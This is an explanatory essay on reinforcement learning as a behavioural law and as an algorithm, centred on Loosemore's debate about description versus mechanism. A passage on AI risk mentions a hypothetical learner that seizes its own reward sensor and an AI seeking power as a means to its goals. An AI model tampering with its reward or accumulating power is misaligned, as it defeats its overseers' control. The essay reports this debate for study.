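# Reinforcement learning as a description of behaviour and as a working model of the mind

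## What does "reinforcement learning" mean in psychology and in AI?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning from the consequences of actions, as scored by a reward. A dog learns this way when it sits more often because sitting has earned it biscuits, and so does a program that gets better at backgammon by playing many games and recording who won. The idea comes from research on animal learning around the start of the twentieth century. Computer scientists took it up in the 1950s, expressed it mathematically and gave its name to a branch of machine learning. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since adopted that mathematics, and the phrase now has several meanings. The differences matter when people say that brains do reinforcement learning, because Richard Loosemore, writing on the discussion site LessWrong in 2015, accused people in AI of sliding from a harmless claim about behaviour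 to a false one about mechanism.

### The law of effect

In psychology, the classic statement is the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in *Animal Intelligence* (1911) as a law of all animal learning. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the bigger the change.

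Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour rather than by feeling. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. He thought only observation could settle what satisfies a given animal, because usefulness is a poor guide, and he listed overeating and alcohol among the most potent human satisfiers. This definition helps keep the law from being circular. An experimenter can establish that a hungry cat seeks out food, and then check separately whether food makes the cat quicker to work a particular latch.

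The law holds only "other things being equal", and one of those things is timing. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which a cat could turn a button to open a door and get out to food. The door would open one second after the turn in the first box, and after five, fifty and five hundred seconds in the others. The cat would learn to escape promptly soonest in the first box and would almost certainly never form the habit in the last. He wrote that an electric shock is potent if it comes just as an animal starts down the wrong path, but has little or no effect if it comes ten or twenty seconds late.

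A researcher can test Thorndike's law with a box, a cat and a stopwatch, without knowing what a "connection" physically is. Thorndike had a guess about nerve cells, but he labelled it a provisional hypothesis. The word "reinforcement" came later. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook on the AI side, traces the word's use in animal learning to the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes. A reinforcer is an event that produces a lasting change in behaviour, so something that only excites the animal for a moment does not count.

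### Reward, policy and value

AI researchers describe the same kind of situation with numbers. An agent (the learner, whether animal or program) is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives the example of a foraging bird, which can learn over many days which fields hold the most worms while limiting the distance it flies and its exposure to predators.

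*Reward* is a single number that arrives at each step, whereas in psychology a reward is usually an object or event, such as a food pellet. Sutton and Barto compare their number to a signal inside the brain that a pellet or a memory could trigger. The number can be negative, so the theory has no separate term for punishment.

A *policy* is the rule that maps situations to actions, and so determines how an agent behaves. It can be a simple table or require a long calculation, it can involve chance, and it can be learned or built in.

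*Value* is the reward that the agent can expect in the long run from a state or an action, given the policy it follows. A state can bring almost no reward and still have a high value because good states regularly follow it, as a bare hedge might for the bird if the best field lies just behind it. Later reward usually counts for less. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the next three steps, the total that matters is

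r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the average of this total over everything that might happen from there. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes at the next step, 0.9 at the step after and 0.81 at the one after that.

The meaning of γ is less obvious, and Jensen gives three interpretations. The agent may prefer its rewards early. Or the situation may have a fixed chance of ending at every step, so later rewards deserve less weight because they may never arrive. Or γ may be a technical device that makes learning less noisy and has nothing to do with preferences. This last interpretation fits best with the practice of scoring trained programs without a discount.

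### Learning a value from errors

An agent rarely knows the true values at the start and has to estimate them. The simplest method keeps one number, V, as the current estimate for an action. After each reward r, the learner works out the *reward prediction error*, r − V, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. It then moves V by a fraction α (alpha), the learning rate, of that error:

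new V = old V + α(r − old V)

Take a learning rate of 0.2, a starting value of 0 and a reward of 1 on every trial.

| Trial | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |

The learning rate stays constant, but the steps get smaller because the error shrinks. After ten trials the value is about 0.89, and it continues to approach 1. If the reward fails to appear on the fourth trial, the error is −0.488 and the value drops to about 0.39. V is in effect a running average that favours recent experience. The latest reward has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. This is useful when payoffs change gradually, but when rewards vary from trial to trial, the estimate keeps fluctuating.

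Psychologists know the same arithmetic from the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which an animal learns only when events surprise it. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) compares that model's error term with the ones used in AI.

An agent that has estimated the value of each action still needs a rule for choosing among them. Always taking the action with the highest estimate can work badly, as Sutton and Barto show with 2,000 generated problems, each with ten possible actions and noisy rewards. Each learner made a thousand choices per problem. The learner that always took the action with the highest estimate found the best one in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, it got a disappointing reward when it first tried the best action and never returned to it. A learner that chose at random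 one time in ten usually found the best action, but because it kept experimenting, it never chose that action more than 91% of the time. So how quickly rewarded actions become more frequent, and whether the right ones do, depends on the rule for choosing as well as the rule for learning.

### Temporal-difference learning

The simple rule suits cases where reward follows the action directly. Many tasks pay out only after a long run of actions, and for these *temporal-difference (TD) learning* uses a different error:

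δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here δ (delta) is the TD error and r is the reward just received. V(next state) is what the agent expects from the state it has reached, and γ discounts that expectation because it is one step further away. V(current state) is what the agent expected before the step. The agent adds α times δ to V(current state), which moves that estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. An error can therefore occur without a reward. If γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state worth 0 to one worth 0.5 with no reward, δ is 0.45.

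Sutton and Barto illustrate the idea with a drive home, in which the driver predicts travel time rather than reward. The driver leaves the office expecting a journey of 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later the car is stuck in a jam, and the driver expects to need another 25. With elapsed time in place of r and no discount, the error is 25 + 25 − 30, or 20 minutes. With a learning rate of 0.2, the driver would raise the estimate for the whole journey from 30 to 34 minutes while still in the jam. A method that learned only from final outcomes could not change the estimate until the driver got home.

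Sutton and Barto describe correcting one estimate with another, which could itself be wrong, as learning "a guess from a guess". Mathematicians have proved that the estimates still converge on the true values if the policy is fixed, the values are stored in a table with one entry per state, and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way.

### Model-free and model-based learning

Under both update rules, the agent stores values but no record of why they are high or low. Learning is *model-free* when the agent acts on such stored values. In *model-based* learning, the agent works out the consequences of actions from a model of the world, a representation of what leads to what.

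Suppose the same driver always turns left out of the car park, towards a bridge, and hears on the radio that the bridge has closed. On a model-free account, turning left keeps the high value it gained from years of quick journeys until the driver has turned left and met the barrier, perhaps several times. On a model-based account, the driver knows that left leads to the bridge, combines this with the news, and turns right that same evening.

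Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between model-based and model-free learning with an imaginary rat in a maze. Left then left leads to a reward of 0, left then right to 4, right then left to 2, and right then right to 3. A well-trained rat goes left, then right. The rat is then placed directly in the box that used to hold 4, where it finds a reward of only 1. A model-based rat can work out at once that going right twice is now the best route. A model-free rat made no turns on the way to the box, so it has learned nothing new about either turn. It will still go left first until more runs through the maze lower the values it has learned. Model-free learning has an advantage when an accurate model is hard to get, and a single agent can use both methods. The textbook counts both as reinforcement learning.

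### A regularity, a problem and a set of algorithms

In psychology, the core meaning of "reinforcement learning" is a *regularity in behaviour*: responses that lead to reward become more frequent. Psychologists seldom used the full phrase until recently. Sutton and Barto suspect that the field's pioneers would have found it redundant, since they took reinforcement and learning to be much the same thing.

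In AI, "reinforcement learning" refers to the *problem* of acting in an uncertain environment so as to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Sutton and Barto count any method well suited to this problem as a reinforcement learning method. They therefore include dynamic programming, a family of techniques for calculating the best policy, though they admit that this feels "a little unnatural" because these techniques usually require complete knowledge of the system in advance.

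But people in AI also use the phrase for a *set of algorithms*, including TD learning, with parts such as value estimates and prediction errors. Sutton and Barto warn that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods for solving it causes many confusions.

Tic-tac-toe is enough to show how the meanings differ. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes a program that keeps a table of estimates of its chance of winning from each position. Won positions have the value 1, lost and drawn ones 0, and all others start at 0.5. After most of its moves, the program shifts the estimate for the earlier position a little towards the estimate for the later one, which is the TD rule without discounting. This program fits every meaning of "reinforcement learning" because it comes to favour moves that have led to wins, and it deals with the reward problem by TD learning.

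A second program could start with a complete description of the opponent, including the probability of every reply in every position. It could then use dynamic programming to calculate the best policy before the first game. It would win as often as any player could against that opponent, so it solves the problem and counts as reinforcement learning on Sutton and Barto's definition. But its policy does not change from game to game. Winning never makes a move more likely, so a psychologist would not find the law of effect in its play.

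Donald Michie's MENACE, a tic-tac-toe machine from the early 1960s, followed Thorndike's law of effect without using TD learning. It had a matchbox for each position in the game, containing beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the matching box. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in play or removed some, depending on the result, so moves that led to wins became more likely. The beads were a policy, since they set the probability of each move, but they did not estimate future reward, and nothing in the procedure calculated a prediction error.

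MENACE and the table-keeping program both improve with practice, so someone who saw only their scores could not tell which of them stored values. That person would have to look inside the machines or find a situation where they should behave differently. One candidate is a position that a player can reach by two different orders of moves. Suppose that both machines have often reached it by the first order and lost. The TD program chooses a move by looking up the value of the position that the move leads to, so it will now tend to avoid this position by the second order as well. MENACE draws a bead from the box for its current position. The losses have not changed the beads in the box it uses on the second route, so they do not make it less likely to reach the position that way.

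## What is the claim that reinforcement learning describes minds but does not run them?

MENACE and the table-keeping program both come to play winning moves more often, so the same description fits them, but they work differently inside. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist, thought people in AI overlook this kind of gap between description and mechanism when they talk about minds. He accepted that reinforcement learning can describe human behaviour, but denied that it produces that behaviour.

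The claim came up in a dispute over AI risk. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejected a well-known family of scenarios in which an AI programmed to be friendly does people terrible harm. He considered these AIs logically incoherent and expected that a real system built that way would detect the fault and redesign itself. He made the same case on LessWrong in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. By his account, people who defended the scenarios kept falling back on reinforcement learning.

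### Two positions

In 2015, under a LessWrong post that described the brain as a universal learning machine, a commenter proposed that the brain does reinforcement learning with a very crude reward. The body might just send the brain more of some chemical when the stomach is full. Loosemore replied that on a loose enough definition, human beings certainly do reinforcement learning. He then separated two things that the claim could mean:

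- One can describe the system in such a way that good outcomes reinforce the actions, or the constructs inside it, that led to them.
- A mechanism controls the system. It explicitly represents actions (or internal constructs), outcomes (or expected outcomes), and links between the two, each with a single number for its strength. When an outcome occurs together with an action, the mechanism changes the number on their link, and this process completely dominates behaviour.

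Loosemore did not object to the descriptive position. He called the functional one "disastrous", because psychologists had tried it for thirty years and it never worked. He complained that so many people slip back and forth between the two. They can then defend reinforcement learning with examples that support only the descriptive position, and draw conclusions that depend on the functional one.

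The functional position is so strict that, read literally, it excludes even the tic-tac-toe program with its table of values. That program changes its numbers in proportion to an error, not simply because a move and a win coincide. If coincidence were enough, a rat that already expected a pellet from a lever would keep strengthening the link with every press, whereas a learner driven by prediction errors would stop. So evidence against Loosemore's mechanism is not necessarily evidence against TD learning.

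One circuit in a brain might store values and adjust them by reward while other processes made most of the decisions. The requirement that the mechanism dominate behaviour also excludes this case, because the circuit would actually carry out reinforcement learning but fall far short of controlling the whole mind.

### Epicycles and marriages

Loosemore compared reinforcement learning to Ptolemy's astronomy. In Ptolemy's model, from the second century AD, each planet travelled on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre travelled around a larger circle. The model described the planets' motions well, but no actual wheels carry them. Loosemore blamed the belief in such a mechanism for holding astronomy back for over a thousand years.

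He used a more everyday example in another LessWrong discussion. A commenter had once escaped a robbery on a path and was then afraid to walk there. Reinforcement learning seemed to explain the fear, since one bad experience had given the place a negative value. The commenter knew on other grounds that the path was as safe as any other and kept using it until the fear went away. Some other process had evidently overruled the learned value, but the commenter thought rewards had shaped this process too. If several attempts to walk the path had failed, they would have learned that trying was useless.

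Loosemore answered by imagining a model of marriage with only two parameters, perhaps costs and benefits. It might predict fairly well how many couples divorce at a given income, or at a given income gap between partners. Nobody would conclude that husbands and wives carry out the model's calculation in their heads. They might, but more probably the simple pattern emerges from something far more complicated. He thought the commenter's account of the path was a description of this kind, and acceptable as one.

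The marriage example supports a weaker conclusion than the astronomy example, because Ptolemy's wheels do not exist but the couple could really be making the calculation. A good fit therefore does not show which mechanism produces the behaviour, and Loosemore needs further evidence to say that reinforcement learning is the wrong one.

### The argument step by step

Loosemore never set his case out formally, but it comes down to five premises.

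1. *A description in terms of reinforcement is cheap.* Almost anything that learns from success fits it, whatever goes on inside. This is a conceptual premise about how little a loose description commits anyone to.
2. *Reinforcement learning failed in psychology as a theory of mechanism.* This is historical, and depends on what behaviourists proposed, what the experiments found and why psychologists moved on.
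3. *Theorists can rescue the mechanism only by adding "extra machinery", which then does the explaining.* It is a conceptual matter when a part of a theory stops earning its place, but an empirical one how much work reward does in a given brain or program.
4. *Reinforcement learning in small parts of a mind does not give the whole mind the same properties.* The conceptual point is that one does not follow from the other. Whether the parts do in fact steer the whole is empirical.
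5. *AI researchers build mechanisms, so the slip matters more in AI.* Anyone who takes a good description for a blueprint may build a machine that fails, or worry about one that nobody could build. That a blueprint has to work is conceptual. That this one does not work is empirical.

The writer of the post on universal learning machines had said that the brain does general-purpose learning. To illustrate how easily a broad description can fit, Loosemore replied that a brain could be 99.999% hardwired, with no flexibility except a large memory, and still match that claim.

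Even a total failure in psychology would not settle the matter for AI, because a machine might run on a principle that evolution never used, so Loosemore added evidence from AI. Programs in a 2008 reinforcement learning competition had to drive an underpowered car up a hill, play Tetris, hover a simulated helicopter and keep a ball away from opponents in robot football. He judged that little had changed since, and predicted that harder tasks would need exponentially more computing power. This part of his case has held up worst, since AI systems trained partly by reward now do far harder things.

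### The "extra machinery"

Loosemore's undated essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* gives his fullest account of the failure. He wrote it nearly eighty years after B. F. Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), so probably in 2016 or 2017. He starts with a rat that presses a lever by chance and gets a food pellet. As he tells the behaviourist account, the pellet strengthens a connection that is "basically a single wire with a strength number on it", and the rat does not plan, weigh up pros and cons or think about food.

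He then asks how such a wire could explain a student who lives in poverty for years at college and later gets a job that pays off the loan. The student has not tried college many times before and been rewarded for it. It is also hard to see how a brain could pick out the actions to reinforce from a decade of them.

His other student is in a library solving an equation with L'Hôpital's rule, a technique from calculus. A wire could explain this only if the student had stumbled on solving that same equation before and enjoyed the result. The theory also has to explain why the right action came up at all, when the student could have been singing on the table or driving home for a sandwich.

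According to Loosemore, behaviourists explained such cases by adding mechanisms to their theory. For example, people might keep records of what they did, occasionally look through them and strengthen a few connections. He objects that the added mechanisms then provide the explanation. If the student needs a memory for techniques, an understanding of the problem and a way to search for a method, these explain how the student solves the equation. A reward connection might still be among them, as one adjustable number among thousands, but he saw no point in mentioning it. He wrote that psychologists eventually stopped doing so, and that the added mechanisms became the subject matter of cognitive psychology.

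An experimenter who packages the stimuli in advance has also done some of the thinking that the learner would otherwise have to do, and may then credit the result to reinforcement alone.

Delay is a much bigger problem for a single wire than for TD learning, though Loosemore would presumably call TD learning's value estimates extra machinery. But a component can do little of the computation and still determine the goal that the computation serves. The model-based rat in Sutton and Barto's maze relies mostly on its map, but it changes its route as soon as the reward in one box drops. However much other machinery there is, showing that reward plays no role would require changing the reward and finding that behaviour stays the same.

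### Local reinforcement learning

Loosemore objected to "global RL", in which the whole system learns through reward, but not to "micro-RL" in parts of the system. He sometimes wrote as if brains did no reinforcement learning at all. In 2015 he called the evidence for it "very poor indeed", and in the essay he called it an irrelevance in explanations of human cognition. But when a commenter under *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* doubted that humans could do without it entirely, he replied that he believed it really does happen in humans.

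He did not think he had conceded much. He thought micro-RL was feasible only at about the level of a reflex or an insect, where it hardly deserves a special name. The visual system probably has some mechanism that builds detectors for simple features. That mechanism might optimise a single quantity, which one could call a reward, but it might as easily optimise several or follow quite different rules. He wrote that reinforcement learning would be remarkable only if it explained intelligence as a whole.

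He also denied that a mind built from micro-RL must have the properties of micro-RL. Computers do all their basic computation in binary, but their programs need not work with binary numbers. A mind could likewise contain many small reward learners without an overall drive to maximise reward.

This is logically right, but how much a local learner matters depends on where it sits. One that tunes a reflex may affect nothing else, while one that helps choose between plans could influence most of what a person does. A commenter called Viliam suggested something similar, writing that the older layers of the brain interrupt deliberate planning with a sense that some option is frightening or low in status, and the person drops a whole line of thought without noticing. Loosemore answered that this makes people only "somewhat sensitive to rewards", which he had never denied. He was attacking the much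 stronger claim that a reward mechanism is in control.

### Replies from AI researchers and other readers

Kaj Sotala objected that Loosemore was criticising an idea that AI had left behind. Nothing in Sutton and Barto's broad definition requires an agent to try things at random without understanding them. Loosemore replied that this again relied on extra machinery. He asked why, if that machinery is good enough for the real world, the final choice between plans should come down to maximising one number, when thousands of components could make the decision together. He knew of no working system that combined sophisticated machinery with such a last step, and he thought the step would lose the benefit of the intelligent processing before it.

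Sotala was right about the definition. Loosemore's answer leaves him with the empirical claim that clever machinery and a single reward do not go together. Another commenter proposed that the human brain combines them, with a powerful system that learns to describe and predict sensory input without any reward, and a quick, error-prone reward learner that uses that system's results to choose actions. Loosemore replied only that the commenter had offered no proof and that his own essay had already dealt with the point.

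The commenter with the story about the path accepted the distinction between description and mechanism, but was not convinced that reinforcement learning was only a description. It was an actual mechanism in what the commenter considered possibly the most general-purpose AI of the time, a DeepMind program that learned to play many Atari video games from the score. The commenter admitted that this was moderate evidence at best, because SHRDLU, a language program from around 1970, had also been the most advanced of its time, and its mechanisms had turned out to be useless. Loosemore responded mainly with disbelief that anyone could rank the Atari program so highly. In the essay, he argued that the program also contained other mechanisms and that its task was simple enough for an insect. The Atari program shows that reinforcement learning can be a real mechanism, since its programmers put it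 there, but this is not evidence about brains.

Other readers denied that arguments about AI risk depend on reinforcement learning. Loosemore's main example came from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had imagined a learner that takes over its own reward sensor and makes it report the maximum for ever. The commenter gjm pointed out that Karnofsky did not treat this as the main danger. gjm also checked the mission statement and research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the relevant passages of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and some LessWrong posts. None assumed that a dangerous AI would be a reinforcement learner, though some treated reinforcement learning as a possible ingredient.

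Loosemore cited his own conversations in reply. He would suggest a simple remedy, such as a top-level goal that limits how far the AI may seek power as a means to its other goals. His opponents would then say that the AI had developed through reinforcement learning, so there was no programmer to write that goal. He named two people who had argued this way, though he was unsure of his memory of one, and a commenter replied that this amounted to two conversations. gjm's search covered only part of the literature, but it is better evidence than Loosemore's recollections because anyone can check it.

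One commenter said that people use "reinforcement learning" loosely when they talk about the far future, to mean any system that acts step by step and receives reward. Loosemore replied that the frightening scenarios no longer follow if the term is that broad. A crude reward maximiser might tamper with its own sensors, but he thought it "almost trivial" to give a more flexible system checks that would stop it. He compared such a system to a teenager who redefines the household trash as the contents of one bedroom wastebasket, but eventually sees that such tricks aren't worthwhile. On this view, people can make the AI seem both possible and dangerous only by switching from the broad meaning to the narrow one. But he gave no evidence beyond the teenager that the checks would be easy to build. Another commenter thought that any system with preferences could have the same problem. Even a congress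 of voting subagents might keep creating new members who were delighted with the plan of creating more.

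## What separates a model that describes from a model of how something works?

Loosemore accused others of switching between two meanings of "reinforcement learning". He called the meaning he rejected "functional", but that word is ambiguous too. He used it for an account of how a system works inside. Others use it for an account of what a system computes, or of how behaviour depends on the environment. This last sense is close to what he called "descriptive".

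### Three meanings of "functional"

Skinner held that behaviour was a function of the environment in roughly the mathematical sense. When a rat presses a lever for food pellets, its rate of pressing depends on whether presses bring pellets, so it rises while they do and falls when they stop. Psychologists in Skinner's tradition still use "function" this way. Stewart (2017), in *RFT as a Functional Analytic Approach*, accepts that the traditional account of learning from consequences is inadequate, but proposes to replace it with another functional analysis rather than with a theory of the brain.

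One can accept a functional claim of this kind without taking a view on what is inside the rat. But the claim does more than summarise past presses, because it implies that the rat will press less when the pellets stop. Loosemore's term "descriptive" therefore has to cover both a curve fitted to past data and a dependable rule for changing behaviour.

Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays rather than by what it is made of, and many cognitive scientists use "functional" to describe what a system computes. *A Primer on Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* treats "computational" and "functional" as names for the same kind of analysis. In this sense, the claim about the rat is that its learning solves the problem of getting as much food as possible over time. This claim could be false even if the law of effect holds. For example, Sutton and Barto's learner that always took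 the action with the highest estimate repeated rewarded actions but usually missed the best one.

In Loosemore's sense, calling reinforcement learning "a functional model of the rat" means that the rat's head contains numbers linking actions to outcomes, and that these numbers control the pressing. So three people could agree on the phrase and mean quite different things by it. Watching the rat press the lever more often would support the first claim well, the second only partly and the third hardly at all.

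### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions that people tend to conflate when they ask how something works: what problem the system solves and why, what steps it takes to solve it, and what physical parts carry out those steps. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels.

Michie's matchboxes and the program that keeps a table of values both solve the problem of winning at tic-tac-toe, so they match at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level, because the matchbox method picks moves by drawing beads and the program picks them by comparing estimates. A person with pencil and paper could follow the program's algorithm exactly, and only the implementation would change.

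In *Reinforcement learning with Marr*, Niv and Langdon (2016) write that many people see reinforcement learning as the "poster child" for Marr's levels because it fits them so well. A theory of how to maximise reward readily yields algorithms, and quantities in those algorithms strikingly resemble signals in the brain. But Niv and Langdon also find open questions at every level. They advise researchers to take inspiration from one level when working on another, rather than concentrate on making the levels constrain each other.

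Loosemore's two positions leave out the computational level. Evolution could have produced an animal that collects nearly as much reward as possible by a method no computer scientist has thought of. "This animal does reinforcement learning" would then correctly describe the problem the animal solves, even though it doesn't use TD learning. The mechanism Loosemore attacked is one of many possible algorithms. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that each level contributes something distinct to understanding a mechanism, so an answer at one level cannot replace answers at the others.

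### Effects and explanations

Psychologists often call the regularities they find "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching lips form "ga" often report hearing "da". The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 2000 that such an effect needs explaining. Citing it when somebody hears "da" only shows that the case is typical. Cummins held that psychology's main task is to explain capacities, such as the ability to perceive depth or to learn. By that standard, the law of effect identifies one of the rat's capacities without explaining how it works.

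*On Models, Behaviorism and the Neural Basis of Learning* (1991) criticises Skinner for stopping at descriptive laws and lists of inputs and outputs, though it accepts that scientists probably have to understand behaviour in its own right before they can relate it to the brain. Psychologists had drawn a related distinction in 1948, between variables that only summarise data and variables that stand for something inside the animal.

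The same gap exists in physics. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives the example of Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits:

wavelength = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

The wavelength is in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. With n = 3, the formula gives about 6,562, which is hydrogen's red line. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at that wavelength. Similarly, a slide rule multiplies correctly using two sticks with logarithmic scales, but it doesn't explain how people multiply.

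Craver ranks models by how much their makers claim about how a system works. A *phenomenal* model only reproduces the link between inputs and outputs. A *how-possibly* model adds parts that could produce the behaviour, and a *how-actually* model describes the parts that really do. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, points out that inspecting a model is not enough to place it on this scale. For example, the equations of TD learning look the same whether they summarise a rat's choices or describe its neurons.

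On Craver's view, a model moves along the scale by matching the parts of the real system. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, turned this into a two-part requirement. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, asked for at least a plausible mapping of this sort.

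Under the simple learning rule described earlier, the value of a rewarded action rises in smaller and smaller steps. To meet Kaplan's requirement, something in the rat would have to rise in the same way. Something else would have to track the prediction error, starting high and declining, and cause those rises. Pressing the lever more each day would not by itself meet either condition.

### Can a model explain without naming parts?

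In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Frances Egan thinks Kaplan's requirement is too strict. One of her examples is the Tunisian desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then heads back to its nest. The psychologist Randy Gallistel proposed that the ant computes the distance and direction home from wherever it is. Egan argues that this proposal explains the ant's success, and lets researchers predict journeys nobody has observed, before anyone knows which neurons are involved.

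Egan's most detailed case concerns eye movements. People can hold their gaze steady for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must remember where the eyes are pointing. In the leading model, a network in the brainstem adds up signals about eye velocity. If the eyes jump 10 degrees right and then 4 degrees left, the running total is 6 degrees right. But every unit in the network connects to every other, and only the state of the whole network represents the total. Egan concludes that "eye position" is a variable in a good explanation but doesn't correspond to any component.

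A defender of Kaplan could reply that activity across the whole network should count as a feature of the mechanism. Egan anticipates this and answers that the brain would then meet Kaplan's requirement just by carrying out the computation somehow. Kaplan told her that only some of the variables need to match components, which allows for partial explanations. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a component. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, challenges the requirement on different grounds, using a mathematical model whose explanatory value does not come from describing a particular mechanism.

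Egan's argument weakens Loosemore's distinction less than it may seem to. She shows that a model can explain why an animal succeeds without listing parts, but she also accepts that a computational model is incomplete until someone specifies the algorithm and the neural hardware. Someone who says that the brain runs TD learning is making a claim about the algorithm, so they need evidence about what happens between the input and the output.

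Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir, in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, use reinforcement learning as their test case. They observe that when researchers stimulate certain neurons and an animal's choices shift, the researchers report that they have mimicked a change in the value of an action. If the model were only a preliminary account of the causes, the experiment should have made it redundant by showing what those causes are. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir infer that the computational account has explanatory value of its own. Their evidence is about how scientists reason, and that reasoning could be wrong, but it suggests that we need more categories than "description" and "mechanism" to cover what these models do.

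### Why pure description can be too easy

Some descriptions fit so easily that a good fit is almost no evidence of anything. The philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson showed in 1960 that enough epicycles can trace almost any path. Even a straight line needs only two circles of the same size. Let the first circle carry the centre of the second, and turn them at equal speeds in opposite directions. If both have a radius of 1 and have turned through an angle θ, the planet's position is

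(cos θ + cos θ, sin θ − sin θ) = (2 cos θ, 0)

so the planet slides back and forth along a line. With more circles of suitable sizes and speeds, its path can come as close as one likes to a square. An astronomer who may keep adding circles can thus accommodate nearly any observation, and success in doing so reveals little about what moves the planets.

We can fit rewards to many kinds of behaviour. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means working backwards from behaviour to a reward that would make it optimal. They recognised that far too many different rewards would make the same behaviour optimal.

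Suppose an agent turns left at every junction, and gets a reward of 1 for each left turn and 0 for each right turn, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always turning left earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Turning right once and left from then on earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Left is therefore the best choice at every junction, and the agent is a perfect reward maximiser.

Any fixed policy, however strange, is optimal under some reward function. If the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, no other behaviour can earn more. Rewards of 5 and 3 would also work. So would a reward of zero for everything, since all policies would then tie for best.

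A toy car with its front wheels jammed to the left can be described as a reward maximiser, but this adds nothing to the observation that it turns left. If someone puts petrol or money on the right and the car still turns left, a theorist can say that it values left turns more.

This supports Loosemore's premise that behaviour is easy to describe in terms of reward, but only if the theorist picks the reward *after* seeing the behaviour. The law of effect is harder to meet, because Thorndike insisted on finding out separately what satisfies the animal. If the reward is food and the food is on the right, the jammed car fails the test at the first junction.

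### Where the epicycle comparison fails

A specific reinforcement-learning model is also much less flexible than a model that can add epicycles without limit. Once a researcher has set the rewards, the starting value and the learning rate, the simple rule allows exactly one sequence of values. Researchers who add a parameter each time the model's predictions fail do move closer to what Ptolemy did with epicycles, and this is the reasonable part of Loosemore's complaint about extra machinery.

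The hypothesis that an animal stores values can be tested in ways that Ptolemy could not test his epicycles, because he could not change a planet's course or inspect the heavens up close. Psychologists can withhold a food pellet, double it or deliver it late, and neuroscientists can record from the brain and interfere with it.

The epicycle in Ptolemy's model of Mars did not exist, but it reproduced the effect of the Earth's yearly orbit round the Sun. A learning model could go wrong in a similar way, by tracking a real influence on behaviour and assigning it to the wrong part.

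Craver's main case is a descriptive model that fared better than Ptolemy's. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a squid's nerve fibre. The equations predicted many features of the pulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained it. The model gradually became an explanation as later researchers discovered the details of the mechanism. When the equations first appeared, no one could have told from their fit to the data whether they would develop into an explanation or turn out like Ptolemy's epicycles.

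### Does the mechanism need explicit values?

Loosemore required his mechanism to represent actions, outcomes and the links between them explicitly. That description fits a table in a computer program, but a system can do the same computation without a table.

Suppose that a light and a tone always come on together before a reward of 1. One learner keeps a single value for the situation, starting at 0, and updates it with a learning rate of 0.2. Another keeps one strength for the light and one for the tone, adds them to get its expectation, and changes each by 0.1 times the error, which is the reward minus the expectation. On the first trial both strengths go from 0 to 0.1, so the expectation is 0.2. It rises to 0.36 after the second trial and 0.488 after the third. The first learner's value matches this expectation after every trial, but the second learner stores only the two strengths,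 which are each 0.244 after the third trial.

With thousands of adjustable connections instead of two, nobody could read the value from any single connection. The value would still exist in the sense the algorithm needs, because the connections would together determine an expectation and an error would correct it. The two-strength learner also differs from one that treats the light alone as a new situation. When shown the light alone after three trials, the first expects 0.244 and the second expects nothing.

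Some reinforcement-learning algorithms do not use action values. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir describe *direct-policy* learners, which adjust the probability of each action, as Michie's beads did. In the *actor-critic* family, one module (the critic) estimates future reward and another (the actor) chooses actions. The actor receives only the prediction error, not the critic's estimates. So if researchers searched an animal's brain for a table of action values and found none, that would be evidence against algorithms that use such values, not against reinforcement learning in general.

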